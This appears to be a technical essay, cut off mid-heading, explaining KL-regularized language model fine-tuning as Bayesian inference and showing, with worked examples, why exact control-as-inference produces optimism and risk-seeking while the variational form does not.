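# What control as inference predicts about failures of KL-regularized language model fine-tuning

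## KL-regularized fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, so it learns to imitate that text, including its faults. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists offensive language, leaked personal information and invented facts among these faults. Developers then train the model further to correct them, which is called fine-tuning.

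KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a model to earn a high reward while a KL divergence penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. The exact solution to this problem is a Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning (the study of learning to act for reward) had worked with the same mathematics for decades under the name control as inference. They had also found failures, such as agents that act as if chance events will turn out in their favor. Whether language models have the same faults depends on how closely fine-tuning matches the control problems in which those faults were found.

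### Preferences, rewards and the penalty

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe, which has three phases. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers. They then have it write pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

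The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a single number, r(x, y). Its link to human choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

A reward gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the gaps. The reward can also come from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) points out that this changes the source of r but not the optimization problem.

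With the prompt held fixed and left out of the notation, the last phase looks for the model π that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here E is the average over responses y drawn from π. The reference model π₀ is the model at the start of this phase, usually the one that came out of training on example answers. The temperature β sets how much the penalty weighs against the reward. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is

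KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

with the sum running over all possible responses. For each response the logarithm measures how many times more probable the new model makes it than the reference model did, and the sum averages this over what the new model actually writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided. A model that puts all its probability on a response to which π₀ gave 0.7 pays log(1/0.7), about 0.36, while one that bets everything on a response to which π₀ gave 0.1 pays 2.30. If π₀ gave it no probability at all, the price is infinite, so fine-tuning under this objective can only reweight what the reference model could already say.

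Computing the KL penalty exactly would require summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible. Lambert explains in the book chapter *Regularization* that developers instead sample a response from the model in training, compute its log probability under that model and the reference model, and use the difference as an estimate. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the output. Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who used the penalty before preference training became standard, called it "KL-control" in 2019, a term from control theory.

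### Control as inference

In control theory, an agent in state sₜ takes action aₜ, receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and moves to a next state with a probability that the environment determines. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the usual goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward on average.

Control as inference turns the question round. Suppose you learn that the agent behaved optimally at every step. What did it probably do? To make sense of this, Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, draws a graphical model, a diagram with a node for each random quantity and an arrow wherever one depends directly on another. States and actions form a chain, with each state and action pointing to the next state. To every step he attaches one more node, the optimality variable Oₜ, which takes the value 1 for "optimal" or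 0 for "not optimal":

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. This restriction is minor, because if the rewards have an upper bound, subtracting it from all of them gives an equivalent problem.

Conditioning on Oₜ = 1 at every step makes a trajectory's probability proportional to its probability under the environment's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. This result justifies the choice of the exponential, which Levine grants may look peculiar and arbitrary at first. If the environment is deterministic, the best trajectory is also the most probable, and probability falls exponentially as total reward decreases. (If the environment is random, exact conditioning also makes favorable chance events more probable, which Levine's variational form prevents by letting only the policy change.) Dividing the reward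 by a temperature sets how steeply the probability falls, and as the temperature goes to zero, the solution approaches that of ordinary control.

Levine traces control as inference to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that a method for estimating the hidden state of a linear system also solves a matching control problem. In 2006, Emanuel Todorov described a class of decision problems that this kind of mathematics makes easy to solve, and Hilbert Kappen reached an equivalent formulation in continuous time through the physics of diffusion. Marc Toussaint used approximate inference on graphical models for planning in 2009, and he and Konrad Rawlik developed the approach further. Brian Ziebart's 2010 work addressed the inverse problem of inferring people's rewards from their behaviour. Levine's tutorial put this work into one notation, and people working on language models tend to cite that version.

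For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action. Levine assumes that all actions are equally likely before any evidence about optimality, whereas a language model starts out assigning some responses much higher probability than others. He notes that the assumption loses no generality, because an uneven prior can be included in the reward. Adding β · log π₀(y) to the reward of each response does this, and it turns his objective, reward plus entropy (a measure of how spread out the policy is), into reward minus the KL penalty.

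### Deriving the target distribution

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Start from the objective with both parts under one sum, and pull out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ( log[π(y) / π₀(y)] − r(y)/β )

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z, so that Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution:

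π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π* into the previous line leaves a correction of β · log Z:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The term β · log Z in the last line does not depend on π, so maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from π to π*. This divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π*, called the target distribution, is the unique solution. Fan derives the same solution by setting the derivative of J to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, and proves uniqueness from the strict concavity of J. The result requires β to be positive, the reward to have an upper bound, and π to give probability only to outputs that π₀ can produce.

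Now read the formula with the optimality variable in mind. Let the rewards be zero or negative, and let P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β). Bayes' rule gives the probability of a response, given that it was optimal, as the prior π₀(y) times the likelihood exp(r(y)/β), divided by the overall probability of optimality. That overall probability is Z, and the posterior is π*. Dividing the last equation by β and rearranging gives

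log P(O = 1) = J(π)/β + KL(π‖π*)

Because the divergence cannot be negative, J(π)/β is at most the log probability of optimality. This makes it an evidence lower bound. Maximizing such a bound is called variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is therefore variational inference.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stated this equivalence for language models. The formula for π* was already familiar from work on control. Their contribution was to derive the penalty from the inference problem, where earlier work had added it as an ad hoc fix, and to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning, partly on the ground that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a few outputs.

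The "evidence" in this update is that a response is optimal, which nobody actually observes. Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and π* a Gibbs posterior, the statistician's name for the result of a Bayesian update that uses a score in place of a probability model of the data. Under a Bradley-Terry reward model, however, the score has a concrete meaning, because exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. So for any two responses, the odds under the target are the odds under the reference model multiplied by these preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Setting β = 1 counts people's preference once, while β = 0.25 counts it four times, as though four independent judgements had agreed.

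### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.035 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.962 |

At β = 1 the unnormalized weights are 0.7 for A, 0.2 · e ≈ 0.544 for B and 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.739 for C. They sum to Z ≈ 1.98, and dividing each weight by Z gives the fourth column. Response C has the highest reward but ends up only slightly more probable than A, because the reference model made A seven times as likely as C. The preference odds for C over A are about 7.4 to 1, and the prior odds of 1 to 7 almost cancel them. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the preference odds to the fourth power, roughly 2,981 to 1, so the prior has little effect.

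The target scores higher on the objective than either the reference model or a model that always answers C. At β = 1, the reference model gets an average reward of 0.40 with no penalty. Always answering C gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The target gets a reward of about 1.02 and a penalty of 0.34, for a total of 0.68, which equals log Z, as the derivation requires. At β = 0.25, the target scores 1.43 and always answering C scores 1.42, so a model with no variety left in its answers would do almost as well on the training objective as the target.

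Conditioning on the optimality variable gives the same numbers. Subtracting 2 from every reward ensures that none is positive. At β = 1, the probability of being "optimal" is then 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C. The average over the reference model's responses is 0.268. By Bayes' rule, the probability of C given optimality is 0.1/0.268, which is again 0.37.

### A wrong target and a poor approximation

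The Bayesian reading splits fine-tuning into what Korbak and colleagues call modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, and inference, which means training a network to match it. Either can fail on its own. Modelling fails if, for example, response C's reward of 2 was a mistake and people would really have rated it no better than A. The right target at β = 1 would then give C a probability of 0.07, but a perfect optimizer using the mistaken reward gives it 0.37, about five times as much. Inference fails when the rewards are right but training stops early or the network cannot represent the target, which leaves the model somewhere between π₀ and π*. More training helps when inference has failed, but when the reward is wrong it brings the model closer to the wrong target.

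The exponential is a modelling choice. If the only requirement is that a chatbot must never swear, Korbak and colleagues suggest a different target, which gives every response containing a curse word probability zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Sampling from the reference model and discarding any response that contains a curse word is exact inference for that target, and it requires no training.

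Sampling can also replace training when the target is the exponential one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) targets the same π* for language models that act over many steps, when users can query the model but cannot change its weights. The method runs several attempts in parallel, uses a small trained network to estimate how promising each unfinished attempt is, and periodically drops the weak attempts and duplicates the strong ones. With correct estimates and enough attempts, the distribution of surviving attempts approaches π*. On three test environments (online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game), the method beat prompting alone and, with enough computation, models trained with reinforcement learning. It is still approximate, because the small network learns the average future reward, while the theory calls for the logarithm of an average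 of exponentials. Since sampling and training can target the same distribution, any fault in that distribution would affect both.

The most widely known shortcut is direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It aims at the same target. The trick is to solve the formula for π* for the reward:

r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β · log Z

Z is intractable in practice, but it cancels because it is the same for every response to a given prompt and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward. The resulting formula expresses human choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so developers can fit it directly to the preference data, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The three responses confirm the cancellation: at β = 1, log(0.373/0.1) − log(0.353/0.7) comes to 2, the reward gap between C and A.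 DPO therefore still targets π* without reinforcement learning, but it approximates π* differently, with errors that come from fitting a fixed set of comparisons.

Implementation details can change the target distribution as well as how closely training approximates it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one by how many standard deviations it lies above the group's average. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the distribution that GRPO settles on, which differs from π*. With groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward gap and keeps only the information about which answer was better. The penalty also differs. GRPO's designers meant it to estimate KL(π‖π₀), but its gradient is in effect that of KL(π₀‖π).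 Vojnovic and Yun find that using the intended divergence and also dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the standard target.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares four ways of coding the KL penalty and finds that only one, subtracting the plain difference of log probabilities from the reward, gives the correct gradient on average. The other three are biased, and two of them led to unstable or collapsing training runs. Fan, too, limits the equivalence to the target and does not claim that practical algorithms reach it. Predictions about π* apply to an optimization that is correctly coded and run to completion, so they may not hold for a real training run.

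Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian view does not explain a result from experiments at Anthropic, which found that the average reward during fine-tuning rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The shape of the reward distribution may partly explain it. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the target at temperature β has an average reward higher by σ²/β and a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ times the square root of twice the divergence. However, this relationship describes a series of targets at falling temperatures, and a model partway through training may not match any of them.

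Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. It remains standard for training on human preferences, but Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course on the later stages of training, describes it as disappearing from recipes for models that use tools over many steps. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models without a reference model. TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, sets β to zero because a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The formula for π* divides by β, so it is undefined at β = 0. As β approaches zero, π* puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses that the reference model can produce, although Lambert adds that a model training on its own samples tends to stay fairly close to where it began even without a penalty.

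## Optimism and risk-seeking in control

Each response in the three-response example had one fixed reward, so learning that the response was optimal could only change beliefs about which response it was. Most control problems also involve chance. If you heard that a stranger left a casino much richer, you would guess that the stranger bet heavily and got lucky. Both guesses are reasonable, but betting heavily is bad advice for the next visitor, whose bets are no more likely to win than usual.

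Exact conditioning leads an agent to follow this kind of advice because assuming optimal results shifts its beliefs about chance events as well as its beliefs about actions. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains that conditioning on reaching a goal favors trajectories in which random transitions happen to produce the goal, even if the agent cannot cause those transitions. This shift in beliefs about chance is the optimism bias. It leads to risk-seeking, which is choosing a gamble over a sure outcome of equal or higher average reward, because an agent that overestimates its odds of winning also overvalues the gamble.

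### Two backups

A backup is a formula that computes the value of an action from the values of the states it may lead to. Levine derives the backup for exact conditioning by working backwards from the last step. Let m(s, a) be the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal, given that the agent takes action a in state s. At the last step, m(s, a) is just exp(r(s, a)), by the definition of the optimality variable. At earlier steps, the current step must be optimal and so must everything after it, so

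m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) averages m(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the agent might take there under its prior. Write Q(s, a) for log m(s, a) and V(s) for log m(s). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

Levine calls this backup "peculiar". The corrected backup, which his variational form produces, is

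Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

Both backups give a policy in which each action's probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(Q(s, a)). They differ only in how they handle random transitions. The corrected backup averages the values of the possible next states, while the exact one averages the exponentials of those values and then takes the logarithm, which gives more weight to higher values. By Jensen's inequality, the exact backup's result is at least as high as the plain average, and equals it only if every possible next state has the same value.

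*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) writes the exact backup with an explicit temperature β, replacing E[V(s′)] with β · log E[exp(V(s′)/β)]. When the values vary little compared with β, this is approximately their mean plus their variance divided by 2β. Exact conditioning therefore adds a bonus for variance, and the bonus grows as the temperature falls.

When the values of the possible outcomes vary a lot, one outcome can dominate the exact backup. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise has an average reward of 0.1. At temperature 1, the exact backup assigns it a value of log(0.01 · e¹⁰ + 0.99), about 5.4, so the agent would prefer it to a guaranteed reward of 5.

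The tilted beliefs have a formula of their own:

p(s′ | s, a, optimal) = p(s′ | s, a) · exp(V(s′)) / E[exp(V(s′))]

This has the same form as the target distribution in fine-tuning, with the environment's true probabilities in the place of the reference model. The same algebra applies too. If q stands for the tilted beliefs and p for the true probabilities, then

log E[exp(V(s′))] = E_q[V(s′)] − KL(q‖p)

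and q is the distribution that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. So the exact backup values an action as if the agent could choose the odds, subject to a KL penalty for moving them away from the truth. That is how the optimism bias enters the agent's choices.

### A sure payment and a coin toss

In a simple example, an agent at temperature 1 chooses once between two actions with equal prior probability. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of +3 if a fair coin lands heads and −3 if it lands tails, so its average reward is 0.

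Exact conditioning gives the sure payment a weight of e, about 2.72. The gamble's weight is the average of e³ and e⁻³, which is cosh 3, about 10.07. Its value is therefore log cosh 3 ≈ 2.31, more than twice the value of the sure payment, and the agent gambles 10.07/(10.07 + 2.72) = 79% of the time. When it gambles, it believes the coin will land heads with probability e³/(e³ + e⁻³), or 0.998. In the formula above, the gamble's value of 2.31 is the reward the agent expects, 2.99, minus a penalty of 0.68 for changing the odds.

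The variational form uses the gamble's true average reward, which is 0. The weights are e⁰ = 1 for the gamble and e¹ ≈ 2.72 for the sure payment, so the agent gambles 27% of the time. It still gambles sometimes because, at this temperature, a reward gap of 1 only partly overrides the even prior.

The coin is still fair, so the actual average reward is 0.21 under exact conditioning and 0.73 under the variational form. Choosing between the two actions at random would earn 0.5, so exact conditioning does worse than ignoring the rewards.

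The optimality variable shows why the gamble is preferred. If 3 is subtracted from every reward so that none is positive, heads is certain to count as optimal, tails almost never does, and the sure payment does with probability e⁻², about 0.135. The gamble counts as optimal with probability 0.501, so given only that the result was optimal, the gamble is the better explanation. The size of the possible loss hardly matters, since tails already contributes almost nothing. Changing the original −3 to −1,000 lowers the gamble's average reward to −498.5, but its exact value only drops from 2.309 to 2.307.

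Raising the temperature weakens the preference:

| Temperature | Exact value of the gamble | Believed chance of heads | Gambles under exact conditioning | Gambles under the variational form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.65 | over 0.999 | 96% | 12% |
| 1 | 2.31 | 0.998 | 79% | 27% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.953 | 59% | 38% |
| 4.16 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 49% | 48% |

Under exact inference, the agent prefers the gamble until the temperature reaches about 4.2, where β · log cosh(3/β) equals 1. Above that, it prefers the sure payment, but its bias never quite disappears. At a temperature of 10, it still assigns heads a probability of 0.65 and would take the gamble over a sure payment of 0.4. The threshold is proportional to the rewards, so making them all ten times larger would raise it to about 42.

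Random rewards don't always reverse a preference. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) works through a one-step problem in which each action pays 1 with some probability r and otherwise nothing. Exact conditioning gives an action the weight r · e + (1 − r), while the variational form gives it exp(r). The resulting policies differ, but both weights rise with r, so both methods rank the actions correctly. A reversal like the one in the coin example requires actions with payoffs of different sizes.

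### Freezing the dynamics

Levine argues that exact conditioning treats the agent as if it had some control over its environment, with a penalty for using it. Such an agent would sensibly prevent the rare disasters that its risky actions can cause. Real agents don't have this control, so their policies can lead to those disasters.

The repair starts by splitting the probability of a trajectory into three parts: the initial state, the transitions from one state to the next, and the actions. Exact conditioning makes all three depend on optimality. The variational form uses a distribution q in which only the policy π can change:

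q(trajectory) = p(s₁) · Π p(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s)

The product is over the steps. Keeping the true p(s₁) stops the agent from assuming a lucky start, like a card player who conditions on winning and concludes that the hidden cards must be good. Keeping the true transition probabilities stops it from assuming that the coin will land heads. The policy is free to vary because the agent does choose its actions.

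The best policy is the one that maximizes the evidence lower bound, which for trajectories is the right-hand side of

log P(optimal) ≥ E_q[log p(trajectory, optimal) − log q(trajectory)]

The initial-state and transition probabilities appear in both logarithms, so they cancel. This leaves the average total reward minus the KL penalty on the policy, which is the objective of KL-regularized fine-tuning with a temperature of 1. Levine calls the procedure structured variational inference because q keeps the chain structure of the original problem.

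Maximizing this bound from the last step backwards gives the corrected backup. At the last step, the best policy is the target distribution, and the value of the state is V(s). One step earlier, the agent can influence the next state only through its action. The true transition probabilities apply after that, so the backup averages V(s′) over those probabilities.

In the coin example, the log of the average exact weight is 1.86, while the variational form can reach at most 0.62. The gap of 1.24 comes from a deliberate restriction, and optimizing the policy further could not close it, because that would require changing the coin's odds. In most uses of variational inference, a gap like this instead measures the error of an approximation made to save computation.

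*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) gives the same variational derivation and credits Ziebart's 2010 work on causal entropy with an earlier solution to the problem.

Variational inference alone does not prevent optimism. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers a mean-field version, which approximates the posterior by a product of simpler distributions. In that version, the transition probabilities still tilt toward high-value states if they are free to change.

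The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The repair minimizes the divergence from q to the exact posterior, which averages over what the agent would really experience. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) shows that minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction brings back the risk-seeking policy of exact conditioning, even with frozen transitions. The average is then over trajectories from the optimistic posterior, so the best policy copies the actions in them. Agents that learn by imitating lucky successes can become risk-seeking for the same reason.

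Control algorithms often use the new policy as the next prior and update again, which widens the difference between the two methods. In the coin example, three rounds of exact conditioning raise the probability of gambling from 50% to 79%, 93% and then 98%, while the variational form lowers it to 27%, 12% and then 5%. Bhole and colleagues cite earlier work for the general result that repeated variational updates converge to ordinary control, which maximizes average reward, while repeated exact updates converge to risk-seeking control.

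Exact conditioning is appealing partly because it has computational advantages. Its backup is linear in exp(V), so an agent can estimate the value of a state by running its prior policy many times from that state and averaging the exponential of the total reward. It can also combine solutions to simple problems into solutions to certain harder ones. Bhole and colleagues prove that these properties hold when changing the policy and changing the transitions carry the same penalty, as they do in exact conditioning.

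In a deterministic environment, each action leads to one state, so the two backups are identical and no correction is needed. This is true even when the agent's own choices are random, because both backups treat that randomness the same way.

Tolpin instead drops the optimality variable and does inference over whole policies. Each policy's weight is the exponential of its average reward, so the method averages over chance outcomes before applying the exponential. For a one-step problem, this gives the same probabilities as the variational form, but the methods can differ when the agent returns to a state. In one of his examples, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while the other gives no reward and leads back to the start with probability ρ. Inference over policies gives the unrewarded action a probability of 27% whatever ρ is. Under the entropy-regularized method, which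 rewards the agent for random choices, solving Tolpin's equation gives 27% at ρ = 0 but 78% per visit at ρ = 0.9, because returning to the start gives the agent another chance at the reward and another bonus for choosing randomly. The variational form removes the false beliefs about chance, but its penalty term still affects behavior.

### Exponential utility and risk-averse inference

The formula β · log E[exp(R/β)] is much older than control as inference. In economics, it is the certainty equivalent of a gamble R for someone with exponential utility, meaning the sure amount that this person would like exactly as much as the gamble. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the general form,

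−(1/k) · log E[exp(−k · R)]

where k is a risk parameter (the paper uses another letter). A positive k means risk aversion, a negative k means risk-seeking, and as k approaches zero the formula approaches the average. Exact conditioning corresponds to k = −1/β. Since the temperature is positive, k is always negative.

Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, call control as inference inherently "risk seeking". Control theorists had studied exponential objectives since Jacobson introduced them for linear systems with Gaussian noise. The connection between these objectives and control as inference ties the attitude to risk to the temperature, so lowering the temperature to get higher rewards also makes the controller more risk-seeking. Watson and colleagues also found that their Gaussian controllers react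 more weakly to the state when it is more uncertain, and that risk-seeking adds to this effect.

Exponential utility permits an exact backup from one step to the next, which few other ways of valuing risk do. But *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) finds that it is hard to learn from experience, because rare outcomes can dominate the result. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, although the growth depends on the largest possible total reward, which may stay small if rewards are sparse. With the 1% chance of winning 10, an agent that tries 50 times has about a 60% chance of never winning. It would then estimate the value as 0, when the exact backup gives 5.4.

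*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) extends the inference approach to risk-averse policies. Ito and Kashima keep the true transition probabilities and replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order that includes KL as a special case. They write the order as 1 + η and prove that minimizing the divergence is equivalent to risk-sensitive control with a penalty on the log probability of the agent's actions. The policy is risk-averse when η is positive and risk-seeking when η is negative. As η goes to 0, the method becomes the variational form, and as η goes to −1, the policy approaches that of exact conditioning. They also prove that in deterministic environments the best policy is the same for every η they allow.

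Ito and Kashima used the method to train policies on a simulated pendulum of length 1, then tested them without retraining on pendulums of length 1.25 and 1.5. Policies trained with a larger η lost less performance. The risk-neutral policy often incurred high costs on the longest pendulum, while the costs at η = 0.02 changed little. This is limited evidence for robustness, since it comes from one task and one selected policy for each setting. Training also failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03, because the exponentials became numerically unstable. They say that this problem affects reinforcement learning with exponential utility in general and that the workable range of η depends on the scale of the costs.

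Bhole and colleagues then put these cases into a single problem. They penalize changes to the policy and changes to the transition probabilities separately. Translated from their costs into rewards, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + c · log E[exp(V(s′)/c)]

where c is the weight on changing the transitions. The policy keeps its own temperature, β. If c equals β, the result is exact conditioning. As c grows without limit, changing the odds becomes too expensive and the corrected backup returns. If c is negative, the sign of the penalty flips, and the agent plans for the transition probabilities that would hurt it most, again with a penalty for moving far from the true ones.

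In the coin example, if the policy's temperature stays at 1 and c is −1, the agent puts the chance of heads at 0.002 and values the gamble at −2.31, so it gambles only 4% of the time. It gambles 27% of the time with frozen odds and 79% with c = 1. The policy's temperature is the same in all three cases, so an agent can choose randomly among its actions without being optimistic about chance.

In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion by asking which inference problem planning solves. Finding the single most probable trajectory treats chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them along with its actions. Fixing the actions in advance and averaging over chance outcomes leaves the agent unable to react to what happens. Summing over all trajectories, as exact conditioning does, counts the policy's own randomness toward the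 value. They show that none of these matches planning exactly when the environment is random, although all are adequate when it is nearly deterministic. Their own version lets the agent react and maximizes exponential utility with an adjustable risk parameter. It is also risk-seeking, except in the limit where that parameter goes to zero and the problem becomes the standard one of maximizing average reward.

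### Optimism as exploration

Optimism can help an agent that is still learning, because if it never tries actions with uncertain results, it may never find out that some of them are good. Watson and colleagues defend optimism on these grounds. When their agent is uncertain about how the environment works, conditioning on success makes it favor uncertain regions that might turn out well, and visiting those regions produces the data it lacks. Their method also lowers the temperature during optimization as the average cost falls, which makes the agent more risk-seeking. They argue that a temperature fixed too high only weakly pushes the agent to reduce its costs, while one that is too low leads it to plan trajectories that the environment cannot produce.

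The upper confidence bound (UCB) is a common exploration rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty to an action's estimated value. In a one-step problem with an uncertain model, a larger UCB bonus tended to make the agent explore too much. The inference method chose well over a range of temperatures because it favored uncertainty only when that uncertainty could bring the agent closer to its target. But if the uncertainty is large and the temperature low, the method infers that the agent will end up near the target whatever it does, so the objective no longer helps it choose an action.

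Optimism can also be useful when several agents learn together. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a formal link between optimistic value estimates and risk-seeking measures, and uses it to design deliberately optimistic learning algorithms. Optimism about a learning partner is easier to justify than optimism about a coin toss, because a partner who plays badly now may learn to play better.

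Exploration is worthwhile only if the agent can learn from its mistakes. If an agent wrongly hopes that an unfamiliar route is short, one trip will correct the mistake. But under exact conditioning, an agent will keep gambling even when it knows the coin is fair, because its optimism doesn't come from missing data. Once training ends and the policy stops changing, exploration has no further benefit to offset the losses from gambling.

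*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) identifies a related weakness. It separates volatility, meaning changes over time in an action's underlying value, from stochasticity, meaning noise in each reward. An ideal exploration bonus would treat them differently, because a changing value gives the agent a reason to check again, while noise only makes each check less informative. The paper shows that the exponential form of the optimality variable, like UCB, does not make this distinction. For example, if an action's reward is Gaussian with known mean μ and variance σ², exact conditioning at temperature 1 values the action at μ + σ²/2. The bonus grows with the noise even though the agent already knows the mean.

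## Where chance enters language model training

The optimism bias requires chance events that the agent does not control. When a language model writes a single answer, chance enters when the prompt arrives, but not between the prompt and the last token. In longer tasks, it also enters between turns, when the model receives search results, a web page or a user's reply.

### Writing a single response

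Treat each token as an action. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action a adds one token to the end. The next state is then the longer text, written s·a, with probability 1. The exact and corrected backups differ only in how they average over next states. With only one possible next state, and rewards measured in units of β, they are equal:

log E[exp(V(s′))] = log exp(V(s·a)) = V(s·a) = E[V(s′)]

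This holds at every token, so working backwards from the end of the response gives the same policy either way.

The same result follows from looking at the whole response at once. The variational form allows only the policy to change. By the chain rule of probability, though, any distribution over responses to a prompt x is a product of next-token probabilities:

q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) · q(y₂ | x, y₁) · q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

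A policy can be any such product, so the restriction excludes nothing. The exact posterior is therefore a permitted policy. With that policy, the gap between the evidence lower bound and the log probability of optimality is zero, compared with 1.24 in the coin example, where the odds were frozen.

A language model samples its tokens at random, but from probabilities that it sets and that training can change. Suppose that after one opening phrase the reference model writes "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and that the reward is +3 for "heads" and −3 for "tails". A second, equally likely opening always gets a reward of 1. At β = 1 the arithmetic is the same as for the coin. Under the target distribution, the first opening has a probability of 79%, and "heads" follows it 99.8% of the time. The agent in the coin example wrongly believed that heads had a 99.8% chance, and its average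 reward was 0.21. Here the trained model will write "heads" that often after the first opening, so its average reward is 2.56.

The proof takes the prompt as given and assumes that each response has one fixed reward. (If a grader can score the same response differently on different occasions, there is chance after the last token too, which is a separate problem.)

### Easy and hard prompts

Now suppose the prompt is random as well, and apply exact conditioning to the prompt and response together:

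P(x, y | optimal) ∝ p(x) · π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Summing over the responses gives the new distribution over prompts:

P(x | optimal) ∝ p(x) · Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses to x. If two equally common prompts have averages of 9 and 1, they make up 90% and 10% of the posterior, because a good answer is evidence that the question was easy. The prompt corresponds to the initial state in control, and Levine's variational form prevents this shift by holding the distribution of initial states fixed.

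The usual training objective avoids this drift by drawing prompts from a fixed dataset and averaging the objective over them. For these two prompts, the maximum of the averaged objective, in units of β, is the average of log 9 and log 1, about 1.10. Joint conditioning would give the log of the average of 9 and 1, which is log 5, about 1.61. The difference of 0.51 is the KL divergence from the even split to the 90/10 split.

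For any given prompt, both approaches have the same target distribution over responses, so the drift would be harmless to a network that could match every target perfectly. Real networks share their parameters across prompts. A model trained on samples from the joint posterior would spend nine tenths of its training on the prompt it already handled well. (Keeping only successful attempts has a similar effect, because easy prompts produce more of them.)

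With a reward model trained on preferences, the drift would also be partly arbitrary, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine that prompt's overall reward level. Adding β · log 9 to every reward for the second prompt would raise its average exp(reward/β) from 1 to 9 and restore the even split, without changing any predicted preference.

### Tools, web pages and users

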